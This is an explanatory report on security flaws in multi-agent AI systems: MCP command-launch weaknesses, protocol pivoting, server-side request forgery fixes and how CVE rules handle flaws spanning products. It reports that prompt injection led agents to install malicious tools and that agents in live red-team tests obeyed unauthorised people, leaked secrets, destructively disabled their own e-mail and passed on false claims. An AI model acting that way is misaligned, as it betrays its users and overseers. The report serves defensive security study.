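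Much of the sepsis gap came from agents attending only to their own part of the work. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and when an agent noticed missed patients, it was less likely to fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with authority to change anyone's module. Srinivasan and colleagues were not studying security flaws, since no intruder was involved and every agent ran on the same vendor's model. But an agent that finishes its own module and leaves the whole program to someone else is in much the same position as a vendor whose product works as designed.

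*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also reports more safety violations by groups of agents than by single agents. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the rules on sharing information between agents apply only to groups.

### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a looser test in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave each its own e-mail account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

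The result was eleven case studies. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and spread unsafe practices to other agents. One disabled its own e-mail program to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone. Other attacks failed, and one agent refused to help forge an e-mail. The conditions were more realistic than in the other experiments, but the researchers chose representative cases and did not measure rates, so their work shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Many of the cases also needed only one gullible agent.

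In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents acted for different people, which is closer to the situation between companies. The models refused requests to lie. But if a person told an agent something false as if it were a fact, the agent would pass it on to another person's agent as true. Two well-behaved agents could easily cause harm that way.

### How many of the experiments mix vendors?

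Five of the six experiments that name their models used models from more than one vendor, but mostly one at a time. Shapira and colleagues ran four agents on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the two groups on separate Discord servers. Only Wang and Mannby report results for named pairs of models from different vendors. They ran these pairs in test software of their own, with several forged sources repeating the same false claim:

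| Lead model | Model that read the files | Same vendor? | Wrong answers in 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | No | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | No | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | No | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | No | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | Yes | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Yes | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1 |

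The mixed pairs did worst, but in each the reader was also much weaker than the lead. GPT-5.5 with GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI, made nearly as many errors as two of the mixed pairs, which suggests the reader's weakness matters more than its vendor. A fair test of mixing vendors would pair equally strong models from different companies, and the table has no such pair. The evidence on cross-vendor flaws is therefore mostly indirect.

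### What the protocol comparisons add

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) rated four protocols that agents use to connect (MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol) on twelve risks over a system's life. No protocol was rated low on all twelve. At the set-up stage, MCP and Agora were rated riskiest. The Agent Network Protocol was rated safest at that stage because it ties each agent's identity to a cryptographic key. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of documents and published work, not on measurements.

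The researchers measured one risk in MCP. Two servers, one honest and one hostile, offered a payment tool under the same name, and a client had to choose between them. A client that took the first tool on the list paid through the hostile server in all 100 trials when that server was listed first, and in none when it was listed second. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it picked the hostile server 52 times. This roughly even split follows almost automatically from the rules the researchers gave the client. The useful finding is that MCP does not require anything that would prevent the mix-up, which two honest vendors could also cause by happening to choose the same name.

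Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, used a list of 14 vulnerabilities to compare A2A with ACP (the Agent Communication Protocol) and CORAL, a system in which agents can also pay each other. They tested CORAL's official software and a version of ACP built with its developer kit, but judged A2A only from the literature, so the comparison can't reliably rank A2A against the others. CORAL's design was sound, but its gateway had serious failures in how it checked identity and permissions. ACP's main problem was that it makes message signatures optional. One vendor could leave them out and another could skip checking them, both within the standard, and a forged message would get through.

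Connecting one protocol to another may add further flaws. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a bridge that passes unfiltered output from a tool protocol into a protocol for delegating tasks, where that output can influence who is allowed to do what. An analysis of either protocol alone would miss this flaw. *AgentRFC* presents its findings as preliminary.

### Why nobody can test every combination

If each product's own tests are not enough, the obvious next step is to test products in pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n products, because each product can pair with n − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. Claude Desktop's 50 extensions, for example, form 1,225 pairs.

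The number of pairs alone is manageable. Wang and Mannby's file-search trials cost about 27 cents each, so running 180 on every pair would cost about $60,000. Engineers can also test several products at once. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing, an established field concerned with finding faults that only certain combinations trigger. Dividing the 50 products into ten groups of five and testing every two groups together would cover all 1,225 pairs in 45 set-ups. However, some products in a set-up might never exchange anything, and after a failure the testers would still have to find out which products caused it.

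Versions and settings make the task unmanageable. If customers use three versions of each product, each pair has nine combinations and the total rises to 11,025. Two possible settings per product would raise it to 44,100. The $60,000 also covers only one kind of attack on one kind of task, and a new release of any product means retesting 49 pairs. The calendar attack on Claude Desktop needed three products, and 50 products make 19,600 groups of three.

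Even a single agent can combine products from two companies, one supplying the model and the other the *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested combinations of harnesses and models and found that unsafe actions still occurred with the safest model, and that changing the harness changed how often they happened.

Complete verification is even harder. Franco and Gershenson show that one can treat a group of agents as a single larger agent, and that if the agents have limited memory, a check of the whole group must eventually end. But if N steps are enough to check one agent, checking n agents may need N^n steps. If a thousand steps are enough for one agent, three agents could need a billion.

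A vendor could reasonably test its product with the few others that most of its customers use. It can't do much more, because it doesn't know every customer's settings and can't control when a rival releases an update. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together in a sealed-off environment, configured as they will be in use, for many rounds of interaction, since some failures take time to develop. The deployer knows that configuration, but a firm that buys two agents to save staff time may have nobody who could run such a test.

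## If the weak point is a shared protocol, whose flaw is it?

Nobody can test every combination of products, but many combinations rely on the same protocol, and one change to it might protect them all. In April 2026 the security company OX Security announced that it had found a dangerous weakness in MCP and had asked Anthropic to make such a change. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected.

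### How a setting becomes a command

An agent reaches a remote tool over the internet, much as a browser reaches a website. For tools on the user's own machine, MCP has *STDIO*, named after standard input and output, the channels that programs on one computer use to exchange text. In MCP, the application that contains the agent is the *client* and the program that provides the tool is the *server*, even when both run on the same machine.

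Something has to start the local server, and the specification gives that job to the client. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the server as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program launches. In outline:

1. The client looks up two values in its settings: a command, which names the program to run, and a list of arguments for that program.
2. The client hands both to the operating system, which runs the program, normally with the client's own privileges.
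3. The client writes requests to the program's input and reads replies from its output, one message per line.

For a calendar tool, the command might be "npx", which downloads a package from a public library and runs it, and the argument would be the package's name. But the operating system would also run a command that deletes files. The specification has strict rules for the messages, including a ban on line breaks inside them, but no rule on which programs the client may start.

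This does no harm while the machine's owner writes the settings, but OX's researchers found that other people could write them in an application called GPT Researcher. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the application's users could add a tool by supplying a command and arguments, which then ran on the computer hosting the application. When the researchers entered a command that did not start a real MCP server, they got an error message, but the command had already run.

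### What OX Security found

GPT Researcher connects to MCP through an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. OX Security first suspected the adapter, then traced the behaviour to MCP's official *software development kits* (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build clients and servers. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* therefore calls the behaviour a design decision that every developer who uses the kits inherits.

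OX exploited the behaviour in four ways. In some applications, it used web forms like GPT Researcher's, often with no login. In others, it bypassed restrictions that allowed only certain commands. In coding editors, a prompt injection could lead the agent to add a malicious tool to the settings. Finally, OX submitted a test package to eleven marketplaces for MCP tools, and nine accepted it.

By OX's count, the work led to more than 30 disclosures and ten CVE IDs, and its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. OX also counts 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The commands run on the six platforms are the most direct evidence of danger. Download counts are weak evidence of exposure, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and attackers can't use a web form to attack an installation whose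 settings only its owner can edit.

OX Security's table has ten products but only nine different CVE IDs, because Bisheng and Jaaz share CVE-2026-33224. The duplicate is probably a copying error, since OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists that number under Bisheng, while the company blog SoftwareSeni gives Jaaz's as CVE-2026-30616. Of the ten products, OX marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched.

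The public catalogue describes one such flaw as a fault in LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies reach many AI models. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), appeared in July, three months after OX's report. It describes how LiteLLM ran whatever command a user entered without checking it, and does not mention Anthropic or the SDK. Lutra Security's copy, *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), shows "n/a" for vendor and product, so a search by those fields would miss it. The entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. LiteLLM (2026) stresses that an attacker first needed a valid key to the system.

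Attackers have since used this kind of flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry kept by Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, describes another way for a logged-in user to run commands through LiteLLM's STDIO functions. The entry lists exploitation as active and cites a June report of a successful attack, rated at 70% confidence.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro reports that LangChain also called the behaviour expected, and that Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with STDIO adapters and make developers responsible for securing their own code.

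The reply about permission fits coding editors, where the agent proposes a change to a settings file and the user can refuse. OX's findings partly support it. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that only Windsurf could be exploited without any action by the user. The reply does not fit GPT Researcher, where the same person types the command and approves it, and that person may be an attacker using someone else's machine.

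The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains that the SDK does not try to protect a client and the server it starts from each other. A hostile server can already run arbitrary code because the client has started it, and a hostile client fully controls the server it started. The maintainers rule out reports that one side can merely crash or stall the other, and they warn, "The SDK’s stdio transport is not a sandbox." Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation themselves.

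That reasoning is sound for a program that is already running, since it has no need to trick its way in. But OX's complaint is about the earlier step, when someone chooses which program to start. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists a hostile start-up command among the known attacks. It requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command, label it as dangerous and wait for approval. The maintainers say STDIO is "not inherently vulnerable", but they concede that a service which starts local servers on request can turn a break-in on a web page into control of the whole machine.

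So the maintainers acknowledge the danger and hold whoever builds the client responsible for it. Their approval rule protects a person installing a tool on a laptop, but it cannot protect a company whose web form lets strangers choose commands.

### Would one central fix work?

OX proposes two changes to the SDKs. One is an allowlist, a fixed list of the only commands the launcher would run. The other is "manifest-only execution", which presumably means the launcher would start only servers declared in advance. Developers would get either change with their next SDK update, even if they had never heard of the problem.

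The argument for acting centrally is that leaving the problem to individual developers works poorly. "Developers are not security engineers," OX's researchers wrote, and they do not expect tens of thousands of developers to each find the problem. OX had to approach each project separately, and most of the products in its table still had no patch when it published. LangChain's reply also shows how responsibility gets passed down. Anthropic leaves the check to those who build on its SDK, and LangChain, which builds on it, leaves the check to its own users. The responsibility ends up with a small project that may not know it has it.

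On the other hand, the SDK has to launch programs, and it has no way to check which instructions are trustworthy. The same command may come from the machine's owner or from a stranger with a web browser, and only the application's builder knows which. LiteLLM's patched version, for example, lets only administrators reach the functions that start local servers. Anthropic could not have written that rule into the SDK, because the SDK has no information about who LiteLLM's administrators are.

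A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article adds that sanitizing the start-up command would not stop attacks through the marketplaces. An attacker who supplies both the command and the server can use an innocent command and put the hostile code in the server. The developer concludes that the problem cannot be fixed in the SDK and that the companies running the marketplaces must screen what they offer.

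OX's results also count against the simpler of its two proposals, a central allowlist. According to SoftwareSeni, some products already had an allowlist, with entries such as python, npx and docker. These are general-purpose programs that run whatever their arguments specify. OX got past the lists in Upsonic and Flowise by choosing an approved program and putting the attack in its arguments. A central allowlist would have the same weakness unless it also restricted arguments, and then it would have to cover every legitimate tool.

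But the commenter goes too far in ruling out any central fix. The SDK could refuse to start a server unless the application's builder had listed both the server and its arguments. A stranger filling in GPT Researcher's form could then choose only from the builder's list. This would break applications that let users add their own tools, so their builders would need a way to switch the restriction off, and some would do so carelessly. But they would have to decide to do it, whereas a builder can now expose the launcher without noticing. The restriction would not stop poisoned marketplace tools, which the marketplaces would still have to deal with.

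Most of OX's cases fail the two-part test for an interaction flaw. They pass the removal condition, since LiteLLM could stop the attack without any change to the SDK. But they fail the conformity condition, because a web application that lets strangers run commands on its host is not doing what its maker intended. The separate CVE IDs fit this reading, because the CVE Program gives each implementation its own ID when the specification can be followed safely. So the builders own the flaws, though Anthropic could have made them harder to create. Although Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025, Tom's Hardware reports that it still maintains the official SDKs.

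### The claim that two protocols are weaker than one

OX's dispute concerns a single protocol, but many systems run two, MCP and A2A, side by side. In the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone, so an attacker can enter through one and exploit the trust between the two to gain powers that only the other provides.

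The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker enters through MCP, and agents connected by A2A trust the compromised agent's requests. In the second, a hostile agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and so gains access to tools behind MCP. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does through the other. The invented example of the mail agent and code agent would fit the first scenario if the mail arrived through an MCP tool and the task went out over A2A.

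MCP's designers did consider other systems to some extent. The project's guidance forbids a server to accept a login token issued for a different service, because an intruder could otherwise use it to move from one system into the next. But this rule would not stop the attack in the mail example, where every token is valid. Mohiuddin's argument is therefore plausible, and the bridge between protocols that *AgentRFC* describes has a similar weakness.

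### Five repairs that involved only one protocol

In October 2026 Mohiuddin presented new evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had repaired flaws he found in their MCP servers. All the flaws were *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. The server often sits inside a company's network, so it can reach internal systems that the attacker cannot.

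- **Google.** MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which machine an address led to, and it followed redirects too freely. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against names that point somewhere safe during the check and somewhere else afterwards. The flaw is CVE-2026-14540, with a severity of 8.0, and Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin.
- **JPMorgan Chase.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched anything. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.
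- **Weaviate.** This database company limited one module's connections to Google's own service addresses.
- **DINUM.** The French government's digital directorate repaired its server for the national open-data platform, which had also fetched supplied addresses.
- **Tangerang.** The government of this Indonesian city fixed a flaw of the same type.

Google's advisory independently confirms the first case, but the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate repairs come from Mohiuddin's own account. He says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

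Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. He wrote that his argument had "stopped being a guess" after that mistake appeared at a large technology company, a bank and a national government.

The five repairs show that unrelated teams make this mistake, but they aren't evidence about how two protocols work together. Each repair changed one MCP server, and none of the flaws depended on A2A. If an organisation using A2A had removed it, the server would still have fetched the same addresses. In a case of protocol pivoting, removing either protocol would make the attack fail.

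The prediction is also a weak test. Request forgery was a problem in ordinary web services long before MCP existed, so unrelated teams would probably repeat it even if MCP contributed nothing. CloudSEK, a security company, cites a count by BlueRock Security in which 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers had this flaw. That share is high, but determining whether MCP makes the mistake more likely would require a figure for comparable web services. Akamai researchers found other familiar errors in three popular MCP servers, including missing authentication and a failure to check text before using it in a database query.

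JPMorgan's flaw looks most clearly like a local mistake. One of its tools did check addresses, so someone there knew to do it, and the project JPMorgan started from did not have the flaw. The five flaws therefore resemble those in the thousands of Android apps with broken encrypted connections, where the same mistake was made separately each time and each flaw had an owner.

A weaker version of Mohiuddin's argument holds. Web developers have learned to distrust addresses that visitors type in. An MCP server gets the address from an agent, which may seem trustworthy even when a stranger's text is steering it. The project's guidance on request forgery covers clients and login services that fetch addresses while setting up a connection, but not servers that fetch pages as part of a tool's work. Adding a few sentences on this would warn future developers, though each existing server would still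 need its own repair.

### Where the July 2026 revision puts the work

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) complained in June 2026 that the MCP specification contained no binding security requirements. That description is too broad for the large revision that MCP's maintainers released on 28 July, which has many such requirements, most of them about login.

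The largest change is in how a server remembers earlier requests. Under the old rules, a client opened a session with a server and included the session's number in later requests. Every request now stands alone, which lets a busy service spread requests over many machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished order, gives the client a *handle*, a reference that the client sends back with its next request.

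This change removes one danger and creates a similar one. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri point out in *The New MCP Specification* that nobody can steal a protocol session that no longer exists, but an attacker may guess or alter a handle if the server's developer has not protected it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that handles pass through the agent's conversation, where a prompt injection could expose them. Kale treats a stolen handle as a working credential, but it works only on a server that breaks the new rules, because the guidance forbids servers to accept a handle as proof of identity.

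The main duties now fall as follows:

| Danger | Who has to act | What the guidance or specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile start-up command | Client's developer | Must show the full command and get approval if installation takes one click |
| Damage by a local server once it is running | Client's developer | Should run it in a sandbox |
| Login token issued for another service | Server's developer | Must reject it |
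| Stolen or guessed handle | Server's developer | Must not accept it as proof of identity; should tie it to one user |
| Reply from the wrong login service | Client's developer | Must check the issuer's name if the reply includes it |

The revision leaves STDIO's launcher unchanged. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) restricts which commands a client may start, so the standard still reflects Anthropic's position in its dispute with OX. Zavodchik and colleagues conclude more generally that server developers and operators are increasingly responsible for decisions the protocol used to enforce. The Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's new home, views the changes more favourably, saying that companies can now govern MCP as they do the rest of their infrastructure. Previously, developers often connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible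 for the company's systems had heard of it.

One of the new conveniences could produce interaction flaws. Web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, outside the main message, so that a gateway can approve or block the request without reading the rest. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message. The gateway might then approve the harmless tool while the server runs the dangerous one. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham described attackers using the same kind of mismatch, between how two systems read the same traffic, to slip past network monitors. This time the specification's writers anticipated the problem and defined an error for mismatched requests. The server can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ, so its developer is the obvious owner of the check.

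Even a good central rule takes time to reach products. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. The four main SDKs supported the July revision on the day of its release, but retired features must remain available for at least twelve months. One of these is an old method of registering clients, which attackers can exploit to reuse consent that a user gave earlier. New products should avoid it, but the attack can still succeed against servers that support it.

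None of the duties in the table covers the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, in which every login was valid and the user had installed every tool. The Model Context Protocol project's security group does list a proposal for labels marking how trustworthy and how sensitive a tool is. Standard labels would make it easier to build a warning prompt into any client, but each client's developer would still have to add the prompt.

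## Can the public vulnerability catalogue record a flaw that sits in no single product?

A flaw in how LiteLLM starts MCP servers received a CVE ID, but the calendar attack on Claude Desktop had none when the security press covered it. Ordinary security tools could have alerted a firm running both products to the LiteLLM flaw, but not to the calendar attack.

Security teams usually rely on scanners that compare the software on each machine with the versions listed under CVE IDs, and staff turn the matches into a list of patches to install. A contract may oblige a supplier to repair any listed flaw above a certain severity within a fixed number of days. The US government also uses CVE IDs in its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. A flaw without an ID can be just as dangerous, but it triggers none of these processes.

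The *CNA Operational Rules* govern which flaws get an ID, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program wrote them for the organisations that assign IDs, which number nearly 500 according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*. The rules use "MUST" for obligations and "SHOULD" for recommendations, and several of those that would help an interaction flaw are only recommendations.

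### Does an interaction flaw count as a vulnerability?

The first part of the CVE Program's definition places a vulnerability "in a Product", which seems to exclude a flaw that belongs to no product. The second part covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone break a security policy, written or implied. That fits the mail agent and the code agent well, because together they let an outsider run code, which the firm surely forbids even if it has no written rule. The definition does not specify whether the second part adds to the first or only restates it, or whose policy counts.

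A record can cover a flaw between two products by listing both. Rule 5.1.3 requires only that every record identify at least one affected product.

The catalogue has recorded flaws of this kind before. The National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST builds on the catalogue, lists one as *CVE-2007-3670*. It affected Microsoft's Internet Explorer on computers that also had Mozilla's Firefox. A web page open in Internet Explorer could contain a link that launched Firefox. Internet Explorer copied the link's text into the launch command without marking where the text ended, so an attacker could add commands. The attack needed both browsers, and the entry notes a debate about which one was at fault. It gives the CVE program's opinion that the fault appeared to be Internet Explorer's.

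A year later, NVD's *CVE-2008-2540* covered Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Windows under one ID. Safari saved files of an unrecognised type to the desktop without asking, and Windows could load program code from the desktop. Apple considered Safari's behaviour a vulnerability only because of what Microsoft's products did with the files. Apple changed Safari for Windows. Microsoft's *Security Advisory* calls the problem a "blended threat" and lists two bulletins that Microsoft issued for its own products.

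NIST's analysts joined the two sides of the Safari entry with a logical AND, which lets a scanner flag only machines that have both an old Safari and an affected Microsoft product. NIST will now do this for fewer entries. SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* reports that in 2026 NIST is concentrating on flaws under active attack, software in federal use and critical software. For other flaws, users depend on what the CNA supplied. If the CNA merely lists two products, a scanner may alert everyone who has either one.

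The August revision expanded rule 4.1.3, which covers insecure default settings and could decide many agent cases. The previous version simply recommended that CNAs treat such defaults as vulnerabilities. Now CNAs should do so when a default is surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable, and may decline when it is consistently well documented and widely known. ServiceNow's agents could recruit each other by default, and customers often did not notice, so the new wording favours assigning an ID. But ServiceNow responded to the report by clarifying its documentation. The rule does not set a date for judging the documentation, so a vendor can strengthen its case for refusing an ID by improving the documentation after a report arrives.

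The calendar attack has a weaker claim under this rule, because users installed both extensions themselves. CNAs should not count an authorised user's changes to the defaults as vulnerabilities if the changes are well documented or commonly understood. It is debatable whether installing the two extensions meets that condition, because users approved each extension but not the combination.

Vendors of agents might also cite rule 4.1.6, under which getting past an inherently imperfect defence should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. This would rule out a report showing only that a prompt-injection filter missed one hostile sentence, but it should not rule out the mail example, where the complaint is that a stranger can run code on the firm's servers. A CNA also cannot refuse merely because a product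 uses AI, since rule 4.2.3 forbids decisions based solely on the type of technology.

Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs also should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available. If a firm writes its own software to connect two agents and never releases it, a flaw in that software therefore stays out of the catalogue, even if the software is the easiest part to change.

### One ID or two?

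Under rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11, CNAs should give separate IDs to flaws that are "Independently Fixable". An interaction flaw does not qualify for two IDs, because once either vendor ends the attack on its own, nothing remains for the other to fix. Rule 4.1.10 fits better. Under that rule, when several conditions cause a vulnerability only in combination, CNAs should treat them as a single vulnerability. The CVE Program gives the example of two programming errors, one of which occurs only when the other does.

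Rule 4.2.14 points towards two IDs. It gives each vulnerable implementation its own ID if developers can follow a shared specification safely, and a single ID to all of them if they cannot. It treats the use of another product's functionality the same way. Agent B relies on agent A's ability to pass on tasks, and could do so securely by asking a member of staff before running anything, so B would get an ID. But A also relies on B's ability to run code, and could do so securely by refusing to forward requests from strangers, so A would get one too.

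The advice for doubtful cases doesn't resolve this. A CNA should assign one ID if it is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, but several if it is unsure whether a secure way exists.

### Who decides?

The vendor usually has the first chance to assign an ID. Under rule 4.2.1, anyone who wants an ID must first approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, meaning the set of products or flaws it covers, and that CNA is often the vendor. When the CVE Program introduced this rule in 2024, it explained that a company that is not a CNA does not get this right of first refusal. If the developer of a small extension is not a CNA, somebody else could therefore assign an ID to a flaw in the extension first.

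A vendor's yes carries more weight than its no. Rule 4.1.1 recommends that CNAs agree when a vendor finds a vulnerability in a product, and no rule asks them to accept a denial. The route after a denial depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **Published flaws.** If the vendor refuses to assign an ID or does not answer within 72 hours, a *Root* must decide whether a vulnerability exists. A Root is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If it finds a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. It can turn to a *CNA of last resort*, which handles cases that no other CNA covers.
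- **Unpublished flaws.** If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the person asking for an ID must open a dispute. If the vendor admits the vulnerability but declines to number it, another CNA with a suitable scope may do so without a dispute.

In practice, the 72 hours may start later than the rule suggests. In January 2026, the program's board discussed a case in which a vendor had denied a flaw that a researcher reported. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the 72 hours are meant to start only once somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. Participants acknowledged that the language was ambiguous, but the August revision lists no change to the 72-hour rule. Another CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record. This shows that a vendor's denial is not final, although this researcher had help from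 an organization that could assign CVE numbers.

Rule 4.4.3 also favours recording such flaws. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. But the rule doesn't help when the CNA is a vendor that is certain its product works as designed.

### The mail example when one vendor admits the flaw

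Suppose the vendors of agents A and B are both CNAs, each covering only its own products, and a finder reports the attack privately to both. A's vendor replies that A works as designed, but B's vendor agrees that B should have asked a person before running the script.

B's vendor can then assign an ID, because the flaw is within its scope, and other CNAs should accept its judgement. One ID is enough, since the attack needs both agents. Once B's vendor discloses the ID, it must publish the record in the catalogue within 72 hours.

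The catalogue will probably list it as a flaw in B. B's vendor only has to name one product, and A's vendor could dispute a record that listed A as affected. A firm that connects A to a different code agent would then get no warning, although A would still pass on strangers' requests. The record's description could explain A's part in the attack, but scanners only match product names and versions.

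### The mail example when both vendors deny it

If neither vendor admits the flaw and it is still private, events could go like this:

1. The finder asks A's vendor for an ID. A's vendor finds nothing wrong with A and refers the finder to B's vendor, as rule 4.3.1 recommends for a flaw that only another CNA covers.
2. B's vendor asks whether the finder has already approached another CNA, as rule 4.2.16.8 recommends. The same rule allows it to send the finder back to A's vendor.
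3. The finder opens a dispute. Under the original policy of the CVE Program (2022), since replaced, a dispute began with the CNA whose scope covered the record and then moved up through the Roots.
4. A Root or a body above it decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it agrees with the vendors, there is no ID.

The flaw goes unrecorded at the second step if the finder gives up, and at the fourth if the Root sides with the vendors. When two CNAs can't agree on which of them should assign the number, Rule 4.2.16.5 leaves the decision to the lowest body that supervises both. But that rule assumes that somebody has already recognised a vulnerability within both scopes. Another set of the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* mentions a "dibs" procedure that a working group was drafting for disputes between CNAs over public flaws without an ID. It would help little here, because neither vendor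 wants to number the flaw.

Once the attack is public, a Root must decide whether it involves a vulnerability if both vendors refuse or stay silent. If the Root decides that it does, a CNA of last resort can write the record and name both products. Either vendor may dispute the record, which may then carry a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The catalogue then includes both the flaw and the disagreement, much as in the Internet Explorer case.

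A finder whom both vendors have turned away is therefore more likely to get an ID after publishing the flaw than before. This conflicts with coordinated disclosure, because attackers may learn of the flaw before anyone has agreed to fix it. But secrecy does little good if neither vendor is preparing a fix. The August revision also removed one obstacle to requesting an ID. Under the new rule 3.2.4.2, a vendor loses its right of first refusal unless it offers a way to request an ID without accepting terms that restrict assigning and publishing it, such as a demand for secrecy.

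The decision still depends on how the Root reads the definition, and a Root could reasonably decide either way. Rule 4.2.2.2 supports assigning an ID because it recommends one when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk, and here the firm may have to disconnect the agents. The firm's choice to connect them counts against an ID. Someone also has to ask a Root to start the procedure, so the calendar attack may have had no ID after LayerX published it only because nobody had asked.

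### Three HTTP/2 flaws, numbered three ways

Many flaws between agents will involve MCP or A2A, and rule 4.2.14 will then require CNAs to decide whether a product can follow the standard securely. HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages, shows how hard that can be to decide. An attacker can use the HTTP/2 flaws described here to overwhelm a vulnerable server directly, so they are not interaction flaws.

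HTTP/2 allows a browser to send many requests over one connection and to cancel any of them. In the *Rapid Reset* attack, the attacker repeatedly sends requests and immediately cancels them. Cancelled requests no longer count towards the server's limit, but the server keeps working on them until it is overloaded. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported in its alert *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023) that attackers used the method between August and October 2023. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-44487* (2023) is a single record for the protocol and lists the vendor and product as "n/a". CISA later added the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the protocol body for HTTP, as the vendor.

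In *CONTINUATION Flood*, the attacker splits the opening part of a request into fragments and never marks any of them as the last, so the server keeps reading until it runs out of memory or processing power. CERT/CC's *HTTP/2 CONTINUATION frames can be utilized for DoS attacks*, published in April 2024, lists ten IDs for this flaw. Two are for Envoy, and none is for the protocol.

*The CVE program's new rules* (2024), by the security company Semgrep, uses the two cases to criticise rule 4.2.14. It points out that neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2 and that no single fix cured either one. If some products used the protocol safely, it argues, then a secure way to use it existed, and each vulnerable product should have had its own ID in both cases. Both flaws predate the current rules, but Semgrep traces rule 4.2.14 to a provision in the version then in force, which VulDB's *CNA Rules*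 dates to March 2020. Rapid Reset was given a single ID, although GCVE lists a separate one for the Go programming language.

Urgency may explain the choice of a single name, since attackers were already using Rapid Reset. The name was reserved eleven days before publication and let dozens of vendors announce their fixes together. But it did not show which products were affected, and the makers of HAProxy, a widely used traffic manager, published a notice explaining that the attack did not affect their product.

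The rules introduced in 2024 have not solved the problem. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University published *MadeYouReset*, which describes an attack that makes the server cancel the requests itself. In a statement to CERT/CC, the IETF's HTTP group called this "an implementation issue" and denied that the protocol was vulnerable. Developers of Envoy and Go reported that their fixes for Rapid Reset already prevented the new attack. The protocol could evidently be implemented securely, so rule 4.2.14 required an ID for each known vulnerable implementation. But CERT/CC assigned a general ID, as NVD's *CVE-2025-8671* (2025) shows, and six further IDs covered particular products.

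This mixture of IDs can mislead readers. CERT/CC lists Red Hat, which distributes software from many projects, as unaffected under the general ID but affected under four others. Anyone who checked only the general ID would wrongly conclude that Red Hat's products were safe.

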